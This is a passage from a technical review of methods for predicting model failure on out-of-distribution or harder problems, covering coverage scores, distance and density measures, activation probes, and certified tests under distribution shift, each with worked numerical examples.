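| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | R² of 0.8 if covered |
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | Lower average error than on an ordinary test set |
| Elements in the fifth period | Materials Project | 93% | Good overall |

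Other researchers had presented success on materials with five or more elements as an ability that emerges in large models. Kangming Li and colleagues argue that this success is interpolation, because 92% of the test materials are in regions with plenty of training data. Critics of the earlier claim had also pointed out that interactions in complex compounds can be inferred from those in simpler ones. That is a structural assumption, much like additivity in the four-cell table.

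Coverage also affected whether more training data helped. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds, going from 100 to 100,000 training materials made already poor predictions worse. For hydrogen compounds in OQMD, the largest database, the average error rose fivefold between 10,000 and a million training materials, as the model increasingly overestimated their energies. Some of the increase in error may come from the model settings, which Kangming Li and colleagues tuned for accuracy on ordinary test data.

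Data from the uncovered region can help much more. In an earlier study, Li, DeCost and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by adding 1% of the test data to the training set, using either UMAP or disagreement among several models to choose the materials. A materials scientist can calculate the true energies of those materials, but an overseer with an unsolved problem may have no way to get answers to similar problems.

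Some predictions for compounds the training data didn't cover were still useful. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were systematically too high, but they had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies, so they could help a chemist rank the compounds. A simple correction might also fix much of the error.

One reason for caution about the coverage figures, which Kangming Li and colleagues note, is that density doesn't track individual errors perfectly. Average error falls as density rises, but some materials in dense regions have large errors and some in sparse regions have small ones. Density is therefore less informative for an overseer with a single target, who needs to predict the error on that target rather than the average error.

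Reducing the vectors to two dimensions also discards information, so materials that are far apart in the original space can end up side by side. The fixed threshold of 0.001 is another problem because the scale of a UMAP plot is arbitrary. If another run spread the same materials over twice the width and height, every density would fall to a quarter, and materials with densities between 0.001 and 0.004 would become uncovered. Setting the threshold at a percentile of held-out training densities would avoid this. The coverage analysis also explained results that were already known, so it doesn't show how well the same threshold would have predicted them.

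The study later appeared in *Communications Materials* (2025). The journal abstract describes good performance on "many" tasks, where the preprint had "most", but the conclusions about coverage and scaling are the same.

### The "wrong questions" objection

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using such scores to detect OOD inputs at all. A distance score measures how far an input's vector is from the training vectors, which is different from measuring whether the input came from a different distribution.

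In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Dogs share the features that separate cats from vehicles, so the vectors for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a dog) above a random negative one (a picture from the training categories). Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

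A better distance measure might not fix this. For larger classifiers, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained a second, linear classifier on the vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar images to tell them apart. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. The linear classifier still made errors. Even with vectors from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult test was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might have reduced it.

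Irrelevant features also cause errors, because most of a vector's hundreds of coordinates may have nothing to do with what is new about the input. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so the overseer can't choose them without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

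The objection to density scores is more theoretical. The density p(x) describes how common an input is in training, but judging whether an input came from the training distribution or a new one also requires its density under the new one. Suppose training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and new inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The input 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely, yet both have the same training density, so that density alone can't distinguish them. Density also depends on the choice of coordinates, so replacing a feature with its logarithm can change which inputs have the lowest density.

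The overseer wants to know whether the model will answer a problem correctly, whatever distribution the problem came from, but much of this criticism concerns a different goal. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues also tested a language model that had learned from one collection of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used the model's own uncertainty as the score for separating those pairs from a second collection. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted at least 95% of the pairs from the second collection. They count these as detection failures. But the second collection poses the same kind of question, so the model may have answered many of its pairs correctly, and flagging those would have been a false alarm.

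Schultz and colleagues' error-based threshold partly answers the objection, because it defines a model's domain by where the model performs well. Density is also easier to defend for this purpose, because few training examples constrain the model's answer in a sparse region, regardless of where the problem came from. Separate experiments are needed to test whether low density is enough to predict failures on mathematical reasoning.

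The error-based threshold doesn't help when the vectors lack the relevant information. In the dog experiment, the familiar and unfamiliar images had nearly the same vectors, so no threshold would have separated them.

### When the representation loses a feature

Suppose an encoder keeps the digits of an addition problem but loses the words "in base 8". The sum 27 + 15 is 42 in base 10 and 44 in base 8, but both versions have the same vector. If the training data contain the base 10 version, every coverage score based on these vectors will count the base 8 version as covered. A model that works from the same vector must give both problems the same answer, so it will get at least one wrong. The missing words cause this error and also keep the coverage score from revealing it.

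This kind of loss is likely when a feature doesn't vary in training. If every training sum is in base 10, knowing the base doesn't help predict the answers, so training does little to make the model represent it. The model's own vectors are therefore most likely to omit the properties that make the target new.

The overseer can test whether an encoder loses relevant properties by using the list of changes between the training problems and the target. For each change, the overseer writes pairs of problems that differ only in that property, such as the same sum in base 10 and base 8, and measures the distance between their vectors. The overseer also measures how far a vector moves when a problem is only reworded. If changing the base moves the vector no further than rewording does, a coverage score from that encoder can't be relied on to reflect the base. This test doesn't need the target's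 answer, but it can only detect the loss of properties on the list.

Another option is to use a separate encoder with broader training. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues found that pretraining on many categories generally improves detection. A broad encoder might place base 8 sums far from base 10 sums even if the model being tested doesn't. But it might also separate word problems about trains from ones about apples, and so flag problems the model can solve easily.

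### Distance and error in shipping forecasts

Kasahara and colleagues trained models to predict the annual fuel consumption of cargo ships, a problem where physics provides an independent check, and compared distance scores with prediction errors. Some models estimated the coefficients of an engineering equation, while others used machine learning without imposing the equation's form. Because the two kinds of model had different inputs, the researchers calculated a separate Mahalanobis distance for each.

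In one set of tests, they sorted the ships by size, distance travelled or speed, trained on three quarters of them and tested on the remaining quarter. For dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal and grain, the table shows the share of held-out observations that were beyond the 95th percentile of the training distances. That share would be about 5% if the held-out observations were similar to the training data.

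| Held-out quarter | Inputs of the engineering equation | Inputs of the flexible machine-learning models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ships | 2% | 45% |
| Longest distances | 91% | 13% |
| Highest speeds | 25% | 3% |

Whether the training data cover a problem depends on the model, since the same ships can be well covered for one model and poorly covered for another. For the longest distances, the engineering-based models tended to predict better than the tree-based machine-learning models, even though 91% of the observations were outside their usual range. Their equation fixes how fuel use grows with distance, and this assumption also held for longer voyages.

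The share beyond the threshold doesn't distinguish a near miss from a distant outlier. Kasahara and colleagues therefore add a second statistic, the mean log excess:

$$E = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_m}{m\,\sigma}, \qquad e_j = \max\!\left(0,\ \log_{10}\frac{D_j^2}{q_{95}}\right)$$

Here m is the number of test cases, Dⱼ is the Mahalanobis distance of the j-th one, q₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the squared training distances, and σ is the standard deviation of their logarithms. Suppose q₉₅ is 10, σ is 0.3, and three test cases have squared distances of 5, 20 and 100. The first is within the threshold and contributes 0, the second contributes about 0.3, and the third 1. Their average is 0.43, and dividing by σ gives an excess of about 1.4. If the third squared distance were 1,000, two of the three cases would still be beyond the threshold, but the excess would rise to about 2.6.

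Both statistics clearly indicated a problem in the most extreme test, in which models trained on container ships were tested on dry bulk ships, or the reverse. At least 90% of the test observations were beyond the threshold for the flexible models' inputs, and the pure machine-learning models had the largest errors. In the less extreme tests, neither statistic corresponded much to the errors of the tree-based models.

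The distances also failed to reveal a different kind of error. Kasahara and colleagues raised every ship's speed at sea by 10%, kept the distance it travelled the same, and used each model to predict the change in fuel use. In the engineering calculation, engine power rises with the cube of speed, but a faster ship spends less time at sea, so its main engine needs about 21% more fuel for the trip. The machine-learning models predicted almost no change. Yet only 5% of the adjusted observations were beyond the threshold for the flexible models' inputs, the same share as in the original data.

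Nobody observed the ships at these higher speeds, so the comparison is with the engineering calculation, which may be wrong. The models predicted total fuel use in a held-out year to within a few percent, so that test didn't reveal the disagreement, and neither did the distance score. Kasahara and colleagues treat a large distance as a warning, but they don't take a small one to show that the training data cover the case. Even if the target problem has a small distance, an overseer would still need to test the model on solved problems that involve the same change.

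## How well coverage scores and activation probes predict failure on reasoning problems

Encoders tend to place mathematical problems that share symbols close together, even if the problems require different methods. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by using cosine similarity to compare 2+3+4 with three other expressions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

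| Expression compared with 2+3+4 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 8 − 0 + 9 | 0.65 |
| x² · y³ · x⁴ | 0.83 |
| 234·2 + 345·4 + 456·4 − 243·3 | 0.78 |

Anyone who can work out 2 + 3 + 4 can work out 8 − 0 + 9, yet the vector for 8 − 0 + 9 is the least similar of the three. The product of powers needs algebra, but it shares more tokens with the original sum, including the digits 2, 3 and 4.

Beyond the four-expression illustration, Wang and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on five subjects from the MATH competition problems. They encoded the problems with SimCSE, a sentence encoder, treated one subject as familiar, and checked whether the distance ranked problems from another subject as less familiar. They describe nearly half of the 20 pairings as random, which slightly overstates the number, since only seven had an AUROC below 0.6. Nine had an AUROC of about 0.8 or above.

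The result could also depend on which subject was familiar. When geometry was familiar, the distances picked out counting and probability problems with an AUROC of 0.88. With the roles reversed, the AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, possibly because the vectors for counting problems vary more and those for geometry problems fall within their usual range.

Encoding the answers instead of the questions doesn't solve this, because different problems can have the same answer and mathematical answers use few distinct tokens. For example, the sum 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Across seven types of mathematical task, the answers in a dataset contained an average of 5,422 tokens in total, only 58 of them distinct, whereas a 2,500-token sample from translations had 1,065 distinct tokens. Encoding full worked solutions gave AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.92, depending on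 the pair of subjects.

### Trajectory volatility

Since the answers end up with similar vectors, Wang and colleagues looked at how the vectors change from layer to layer. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, on simple word problems. The vectors changed little up to about layer 20. The changes then grew, but they soon shrank again for familiar problems and stayed large for out-of-distribution ones.

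Their trajectory volatility score measures this in four steps.

1. Run the model on the training problems and, at each layer, average the vectors of the tokens in its answer.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of these averages separately for each layer.
3. Run the model on the target and calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of its average vector at each layer.
4. Average the size of the change in this distance from one layer to the next.

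If f₀ is the squared distance at the input and f₁ to f_L are those at the L layers, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lvert f_l - f_{l-1} \rvert$$

If the squared distances for one problem are 10, 12, 11 and 12 across four layers, the changes between layers are 2, 1 and 1, and the volatility score is their average, about 1.3. A problem with distances of 10, 30, 15 and 40 scores 20. But a problem with a distance of 100 at every layer scores 0, even though it is farther from the training data than the other two. An overseer who uses volatility should look at the distances too. The model also has to attempt the problem before the score can be computed, although nobody has to know the correct answer.

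To test the score, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 and GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 360 problems from MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. They then mixed held-out MultiArith problems with an equal number from another dataset and measured how well each score separated the two datasets. The far-shift tests used the five MATH subjects, and the near-shift tests used other sets of word problems, including GSM8K. The table gives the average AUROC for Llama 2. Perplexity, in the last row, measures how improbable an answer's tokens are according to the model.

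| Score | Far shift | Near shift |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory volatility | 0.988 | 0.926 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the question | 0.759 | 0.603 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the answer | 0.749 | 0.445 |
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 |

Volatility also did well on GPT2-XL, at 0.935 and 0.949. But the method is sensitive to details such as smoothing, which raised the far-shift result on GPT2-XL to 0.965 but lowered the near-shift result on Llama 2 from 0.926 to 0.570, even though Wang and colleagues reported the best of five smoothing settings.

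### Recognising another dataset is not predicting failure

These AUROCs measure how well a score distinguishes problems from different datasets. One of the near-shift datasets, SingleOp, contains only single-operation problems, so it counts as OOD but is probably easier than the training set.

Wang and colleagues also compared volatility with whether the model's answers were correct, and found a rank correlation (Spearman's) of about 0.15 on Llama 2. They present this as a sign that the score substantially reflects the quality of the answers, because the other scores did worse. It is still a weak relationship. If a share p of the answers are correct, a rank correlation of ρ corresponds to

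$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With ρ = 0.15, this gives an AUROC of 0.59 if half the answers are correct and 0.64 if a tenth are. On the same model, the score separated the datasets with an AUROC above 0.9.

Even the 0.15 may overstate how well the score predicts correctness, because Wang and colleagues calculated it on MultiArith and the new dataset together. The model was probably more accurate on MultiArith, so a score that only distinguished MultiArith from the new dataset would still have correlated with correctness. On the other hand, they counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which could have weakened a real relationship. The far-shift problems were harder than the training problems, so this was at least a partial test of predicting failure on harder problems, and the score did poorly.

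### From detection rates to decisions

An overseer can't tell from an AUROC alone what share of flags will be right, because that also depends on how many of the problems are OOD. In the near-shift test on Llama 2, a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD problems also flagged 28.4% of the familiar ones. If 100 of an overseer's next 1,000 problems were OOD and the same rates applied, the threshold would flag 95 OOD problems and about 256 familiar ones, so only about 27% of the flags would be right.

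| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 256 | 644 | 900 |
| Total | 351 | 649 | 1,000 |

Only 95 of the 351 flagged problems (27%) are out of distribution (OOD). If half of all the problems tested were OOD, as in Wang and colleagues' test sets, about 77% of the flagged problems would be OOD.

These figures describe whether problems are OOD, not whether the model fails on them. If the model fails on a tenth of the familiar problems regardless of their score, the 649 problems that the threshold doesn't flag include about 64 failures on familiar problems and at most 5 on OOD problems. To estimate false assurances and false alarms, the overseer needs to know what shares of the model's failures and successes the threshold flags.

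### Probes that predict success

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. The overseer can fit one to predict success by having the model attempt problems with known answers and marking each attempt right or wrong. The overseer then doesn't need to determine whether a problem is out of distribution (OOD) to predict failure, but the probe may not work on problems unlike those used to fit it.

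Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fitted a simple probe to vectors the model produces after reading a question but before starting its answer. They separately averaged the vectors for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong, then drew a line from the "wrong" average to the "correct" one. A new question's score is its vector's position along that line.

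For example, suppose the averages are (3,1) for right answers and (1,1) for wrong ones. The line runs along the first coordinate, and the midpoint is at 2. A question with the vector (2.5, 1) scores 0.5, on the side of the right answers. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score, so a question with the vector (2.5, 40) also scores 0.5, even though it may be unlike anything in the training data. A probe can therefore predict success for a problem that a distance score would flag.

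Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other subjects, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | AUROC (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held-out questions | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Countries that cities belong to | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
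| Simple arithmetic, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 to 0.60 |

For comparison, they trained classifiers on a separate encoder's vectors for the question text. The best classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but on simple arithmetic that classifier's AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.53. The probe's transfer to other factual questions therefore seems to depend on information in the model's own vectors.

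The probe fitted on trivia questions didn't transfer to GSM8K, and adding more trivia questions didn't help. Probes fitted on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on other GSM8K problems, so the activation vectors contain information about success on GSM8K that the trivia probe doesn't detect. GSM8K differs from trivia in subject, number of steps and question form, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. The good results on simple arithmetic suggest that numbers alone are not the cause.

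Probes work better when they are fitted on reasoning problems. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) fits a probe to predict whether a model's program will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.88 over 50 random splits of the tasks, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. Random splits give fitting and test sets of similar difficulty, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would do on harder programs.

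### Reasoning effort and human difficulty

A probe applied before a model reasons at length has to predict success that may depend on what happens during the reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three settings for reasoning effort. For each problem, they sampled five answers and predicted whether the most common one would be correct. The figures are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 (30 competition problems).

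| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe's predictions became less accurate as the model improved. The neural network recovered much of that accuracy at high effort, which suggests that the vectors still contain information about success, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

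Some of the variation may be noise. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (93.3%), so the AUROC there depends on how the probe ranked two failures, yet that score makes up a third of the average. But the linear probe also weakened on a separate test of nearly 3,000 competition problems, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Part of that drop may have occurred because the model solved more of the problems on every attempt, which left less variation to predict.

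These competition problems also have difficulty ratings that Ding and colleagues derived from students' results. Probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but reached only 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. Yet the human ratings were a worse guide to which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail, at every level of reasoning effort. The model also wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the model is likely to fail.

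Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should solve each problem. On MATH, this routing matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. They fitted and tested the probes on the same kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe fitted on easy problems works on harder ones.

### Telling hard questions from easy ones

A probe can get a good AUROC just by recognising which questions are hard. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that most positive results on probes don't control for this. Other research shows that difficulty can be read from a model's internal vectors.

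In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. It solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. With those success rates, a probe that used difficulty alone, labeling each problem easy or hard, would predict whether the model succeeds with an AUROC of 0.77.

David's probe, applied after the first four tokens of reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.84. It captured some information beyond the easy-or-hard label, since it scored 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. But David compared it only with the length of the reasoning so far and the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, which together reached 0.59 at best. This comparison makes the probe look more impressive than a comparison with difficulty would.

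Solutions could be at most 512 tokens long, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so cut-off solutions could account for most of the roughly 620 failures. The probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be cut off. David also fitted the probe on easy and hard problems together, so the hard test problems were no harder than those it had been fitted on.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes question difficulty in its comparison. Once difficulty is included, hidden states from early in the reasoning add little to predictions of which questions the model will get right, but they still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. They could therefore help the overseer choose among several attempts at the target. They are less useful for deciding whether to trust the model on the target at all, especially if every problem under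 consideration is hard.

### Sparser activations

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, propose a measure that doesn't need marked attempts. They found that harder inputs tend to produce sparser vectors in a language model's last layer, meaning that a few coordinates account for more of the vector's total size. For a vector h with d coordinates, their main measure is

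$$\text{Top-}k\text{ energy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

where T_k is the set of the largest k% of coordinates, ignoring their signs. Take a vector with ten coordinates. If all of them are 1, the top-10% energy is 1/10. If one of them is 3 instead, it is 9/18, or 0.5.

Sparsity rose with the difficulty level of MATH problems, with the length of the context, and when the context contradicted what the model had learned. It also rose when Jin and colleagues added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, going from 10 options to 15 and then 20, which they treat as a way to raise difficulty without changing the question. Length could explain some of this last increase, because extra options lengthen the prompt, and longer contexts produced sparser vectors in their experiments.

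Sparsity is a much weaker measure for a single problem, and Jin and colleagues call it noisy on individual examples. They report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the link between sparsity and difficulty on a sample of 10,000 mathematics problems. With a sample that large, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value, and it would leave about 95% of the variation in sparsity unexplained.

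They also trained small models from scratch on invented facts and rules. For the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, the table shows the results after 2,500 training steps.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen in training | 81% | 29.6% |
| Familiar kinds of rule | 63% | 29.8% |
| OOD combinations of rules | 38% | 30.1% |

Accuracy fell by more than half while sparsity barely changed. During training, by contrast, top-5% energy on a fixed set of familiar examples rose to about 32% and then fell to 28%. A threshold chosen for one version of a model might therefore be useless for the next. The smaller models showed no clear pattern.

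Jin and colleagues measured sparsity on problems harder than those the models had learned, including the OOD combinations. But they compared groups of problems of different difficulty and did not test how well sparsity predicts which individual answers will be wrong.

### Rewording

A probe can also become less accurate when the wording of a problem changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied probes that judge whether a statement is true. They altered the statements by adding typos, using unusual word order, or translating them into French or Spanish. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. The lower the probability the model assigned to the altered text, the worse the probes did, across all ten models and four datasets.

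Haller and colleagues fitted new probes on text with alterations such as typos, rather than reusing probes fitted on clean text, so the decline suggests that the model's vectors separated true from false less clearly. The decline remained when they restricted the analysis to multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

This result means that a low probe score on a problem with unusual notation could be a false alarm. It doesn't test easy-to-hard generalization, because the alterations didn't make the facts themselves harder. The overseer can use the rewording check for encoders here too. If scores vary as much across several wordings of the target as they do across easy and hard problems, the overseer can learn very little from a single score.

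### Finding where the reasoning failed

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined attempts by two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) at hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from different points in each failed attempt, usually 8 or 16 times, to see how often it could still reach the correct answer.

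In the most common type of failure, which they call a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded even from the beginning. In a near miss, it could still succeed from every point they tested. In the remaining cases, it could succeed from points up to a certain step, here called the fatal step, but almost never from later points.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether each attempt's final answer was correct. It had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model rechecked its work. The improvement is real but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that the probe uses information in the hidden states.

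For the larger model, the probe predicted at least a 50% chance of success for 81% of the failed attempts with a fatal step and 47% of the near misses. The figure for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%. An overseer most needs to catch capability gaps, because another attempt is unlikely to help.

The probe was nevertheless well calibrated: its predicted chances of success matched the actual success rates. Suppose it gives 1,000 attempts an 85% chance of success and 150 of them fail. The prediction is right on average, but a 50% cutoff would miss all 150 failures. A cutoff of about 95% would catch more failures but also reject more correct answers. That cutoff suits an overseer for whom a false assurance does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm.

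Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the fatal step. It usually comes about 70% to 75% of the way through an attempt, so they used a fixed fraction of the attempt's length as their baseline guess. With the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this baseline in any of ten training runs. Averaging five of these probes beat it under one of two training settings, which suggests that the probes detected slightly more than length. The labels may also be too noisy to show a small improvement, because each depends on only a few restarts.

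All of these probes require a finished or partly finished attempt at the problem. The held-out problems came from the same collections as the problems used to fit the probes, so they were not systematically harder.

### Testing a probe on harder problems

None of these studies trains a probe to predict success using only easy problems and then tests it on harder ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues test probes on a different subject from the one used in training, and *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests them on other benchmarks and programming languages. An overseer who wants to use a probe would have to run the easy-to-hard test on problems with known solutions.

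1. Fit the probe and choose its threshold using only problems of the kind the model was trained on.
2. Apply it without changes to harder solved problems that differ from these in the same way as the target.
3. Calculate the AUROC among problems of similar difficulty, and compare the probe with simple predictors such as length and estimated difficulty.
4. Count the failures among the problems that pass.

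The last step matters even if the probe works equally well on hard problems. Suppose it passes 90% of the problems the model solves and 20% of those it fails. Of 1,000 easy problems, the model solves 900, so the probe passes 810 successes and 20 failures, and 2.4% of the passed problems are failures. Of 1,000 harder problems, the model solves only 300. The same probe and threshold pass 270 successes and 140 failures, so 34% of the passed problems are failures.

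## Tests that come with a proof

Testing a probe on harder problems requires answers to some of them. Theorists have studied whether an algorithm can bound its error on new problems without any answers to them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) formalize this question in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*.

The algorithm receives problems with answers from a training distribution, problems without answers from a test distribution, and a class of candidate rules. In the simplest version, one rule in the class gives the correct answer to every problem from both distributions. The algorithm either rejects the test problems or accepts them and returns a predictor.

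The algorithm must meet two conditions with high probability. Soundness requires that if the algorithm accepts, its predictor has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution. Completeness requires that the algorithm accept if the test problems follow the same distribution as the training problems. Without completeness, an algorithm that rejected everything would qualify. The definition assumes nothing about how the test problems differ from the training problems.

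### What the algorithm compares

A simple class of rules labels every number below some threshold "no" and every number above it "yes". Suppose the training data are 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 10, the largest "no" is 6.20, and the smallest "yes" is 6.22. Every threshold in this gap fits the data, and two such thresholds can disagree only about numbers in the gap, so the algorithm counts the test numbers that fall there. If 1 of 500 test numbers does, it can accept, because any threshold in the gap labels the other 499 correctly. If 100 of the 500 do, it rejects. A test set from the training distribution would pass, because only about 0.2% of numbers from that distribution fall in the gap.

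The test does not use distance from the training data. Numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 pass because every remaining candidate answers "yes" to them, whereas a nearest-neighbour score would flag them all. Numbers between 6.20 and 6.22 fail, although they are in the middle of the training range. Klivans and colleagues call this gap the disagreement region. Their formal version also counts rules that fit the training distribution almost perfectly. The training structure includes all numbers outside the gap, because the data and the assumption of a single threshold determine their answers.

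For many classes the disagreement region is too large to be useful, so Klivans and colleagues also compare moments. A moment is the average of a feature, or of several features multiplied together. For example, arithmetic word problems might have one feature that is 1 if the problem involves a percentage and another that is 1 if it involves a fee. In training, a third of the problems involve neither, a third only a percentage and a third only a fee. In the test set, two thirds involve neither and a third involve both. Each feature averages 1/3 in both sets, but their product averages 0 in training and 1/3 in the test set. An algorithm that compares the averages of products of two features would reject this test set.

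Matching moments give a guarantee because the squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. If those moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training problems also nearly agree on the test problems. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the training answers, coded +1 and −1, and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. The proof also requires the true rule to lie everywhere between two polynomials that are close together on average in training. Small decision trees, for example, meet this condition.

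This comparison can raise a false alarm. If the effects of percentages and fees add, a model that has learned each effect also gets problems with both right, but the moments differ and the algorithm still rejects.

### The term that needs hard answers

So far, one rule in the class has been correct everywhere. If no such rule exists, the error bound has to include

$$\lambda = \min_{f \in \mathcal{C}} \big[\text{training error of } f + \text{test error of } f\big]$$

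where C is the class of rules. Suppose one rule is wrong on 1% of the training problems and 30% of the hard ones, and another is wrong on 4% and 10%. If no rule has a lower total than the second, λ is 14%. The training errors are measurable, but the test errors require answers to hard problems. An overseer who had those answers for a random sample of hard problems could measure the model's error directly and wouldn't need a certificate.

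The gap test can fail when λ is not zero, as the threshold example shows. Suppose the true answer goes back to "no" above 500. The numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 still pass the gap test, but the predictor gets every one of them wrong. The theorem behind the gap test still holds, because it covers only the case λ = 0. Here λ is about 0.38, because the best rule in the class answers "no" to everything, which is wrong for about 38% of the training numbers and none of the test numbers.

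Other algorithms tolerate a positive λ, but their error bounds include a multiple of it. For the moment method, Klivans and colleagues prove a bound of 32λ + ε. If λ is 2%, the first term alone is 64%, which is worse than the 50% error from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. A bound of 2λ + ε is possible in principle, but the known algorithms that achieve it take exponential time even for simple classes.

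No algorithm can avoid the dependence on λ. When the test problems follow the training distribution and have the same answers as in training, completeness requires the algorithm to accept, and soundness requires its predictor to be nearly always right. If every test answer is then reversed but the problems stay the same, the algorithm receives exactly the same data. It therefore accepts again and returns the same predictor, which is now nearly always wrong. After the reversal λ is 1, because any rule that is right about a problem in training is wrong about it in the test.

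Klivans and colleagues call this case contrived because the training data carry no information about the test answers. But the argument doesn't require every answer to be reversed. If a tenth of them change, λ is 10% and the predictor's error is also about 10%. The algorithm can check how the problems differ, but it has to assume that some rule in the class works for both the easy and the hard ones, which is a structural assumption like additivity.

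### What a certificate costs

For some classes, a certificate requires an infeasible amount of data. A rule is monotone if changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". With d such features and an allowed error of 10%, Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04d) training problems, or at least that many test problems, once d is large enough. At d = 1,000, the formula gives about a trillion. Without a shift, the time needed to learn a monotone rule grows much more slowly, with roughly √d in the exponent.

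Rules that answer "yes" when a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold take less computation to certify, but a test based on the disagreement region can fail for them. If the threshold is so high that every training answer is "no", the data contain almost no information about the weights, and rules that fit equally well give different answers across much of the input space. For this case, Klivans and colleagues use moments to check that the test inputs are rarely extreme in any direction. If so, "no" is the right answer for nearly all of them.

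Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the method to neural networks with numerical answers. Their algorithm builds a set of features from both the training and the test problems and compares how those features vary together in each. If it accepts, the predictor satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{opt} + \lambda + \varepsilon$$

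where opt is the lowest training error in the class and all errors are root-mean-square. For bounded training inputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid units (a standard smooth type), the running time is polynomial. For more general networks it is exponential in 1/ε, and each additional layer doubles a factor in the exponent, so the method is out of reach for networks as deep as a language model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also need a limit on how extreme the test answers can be, and prove that some such limit is necessary.

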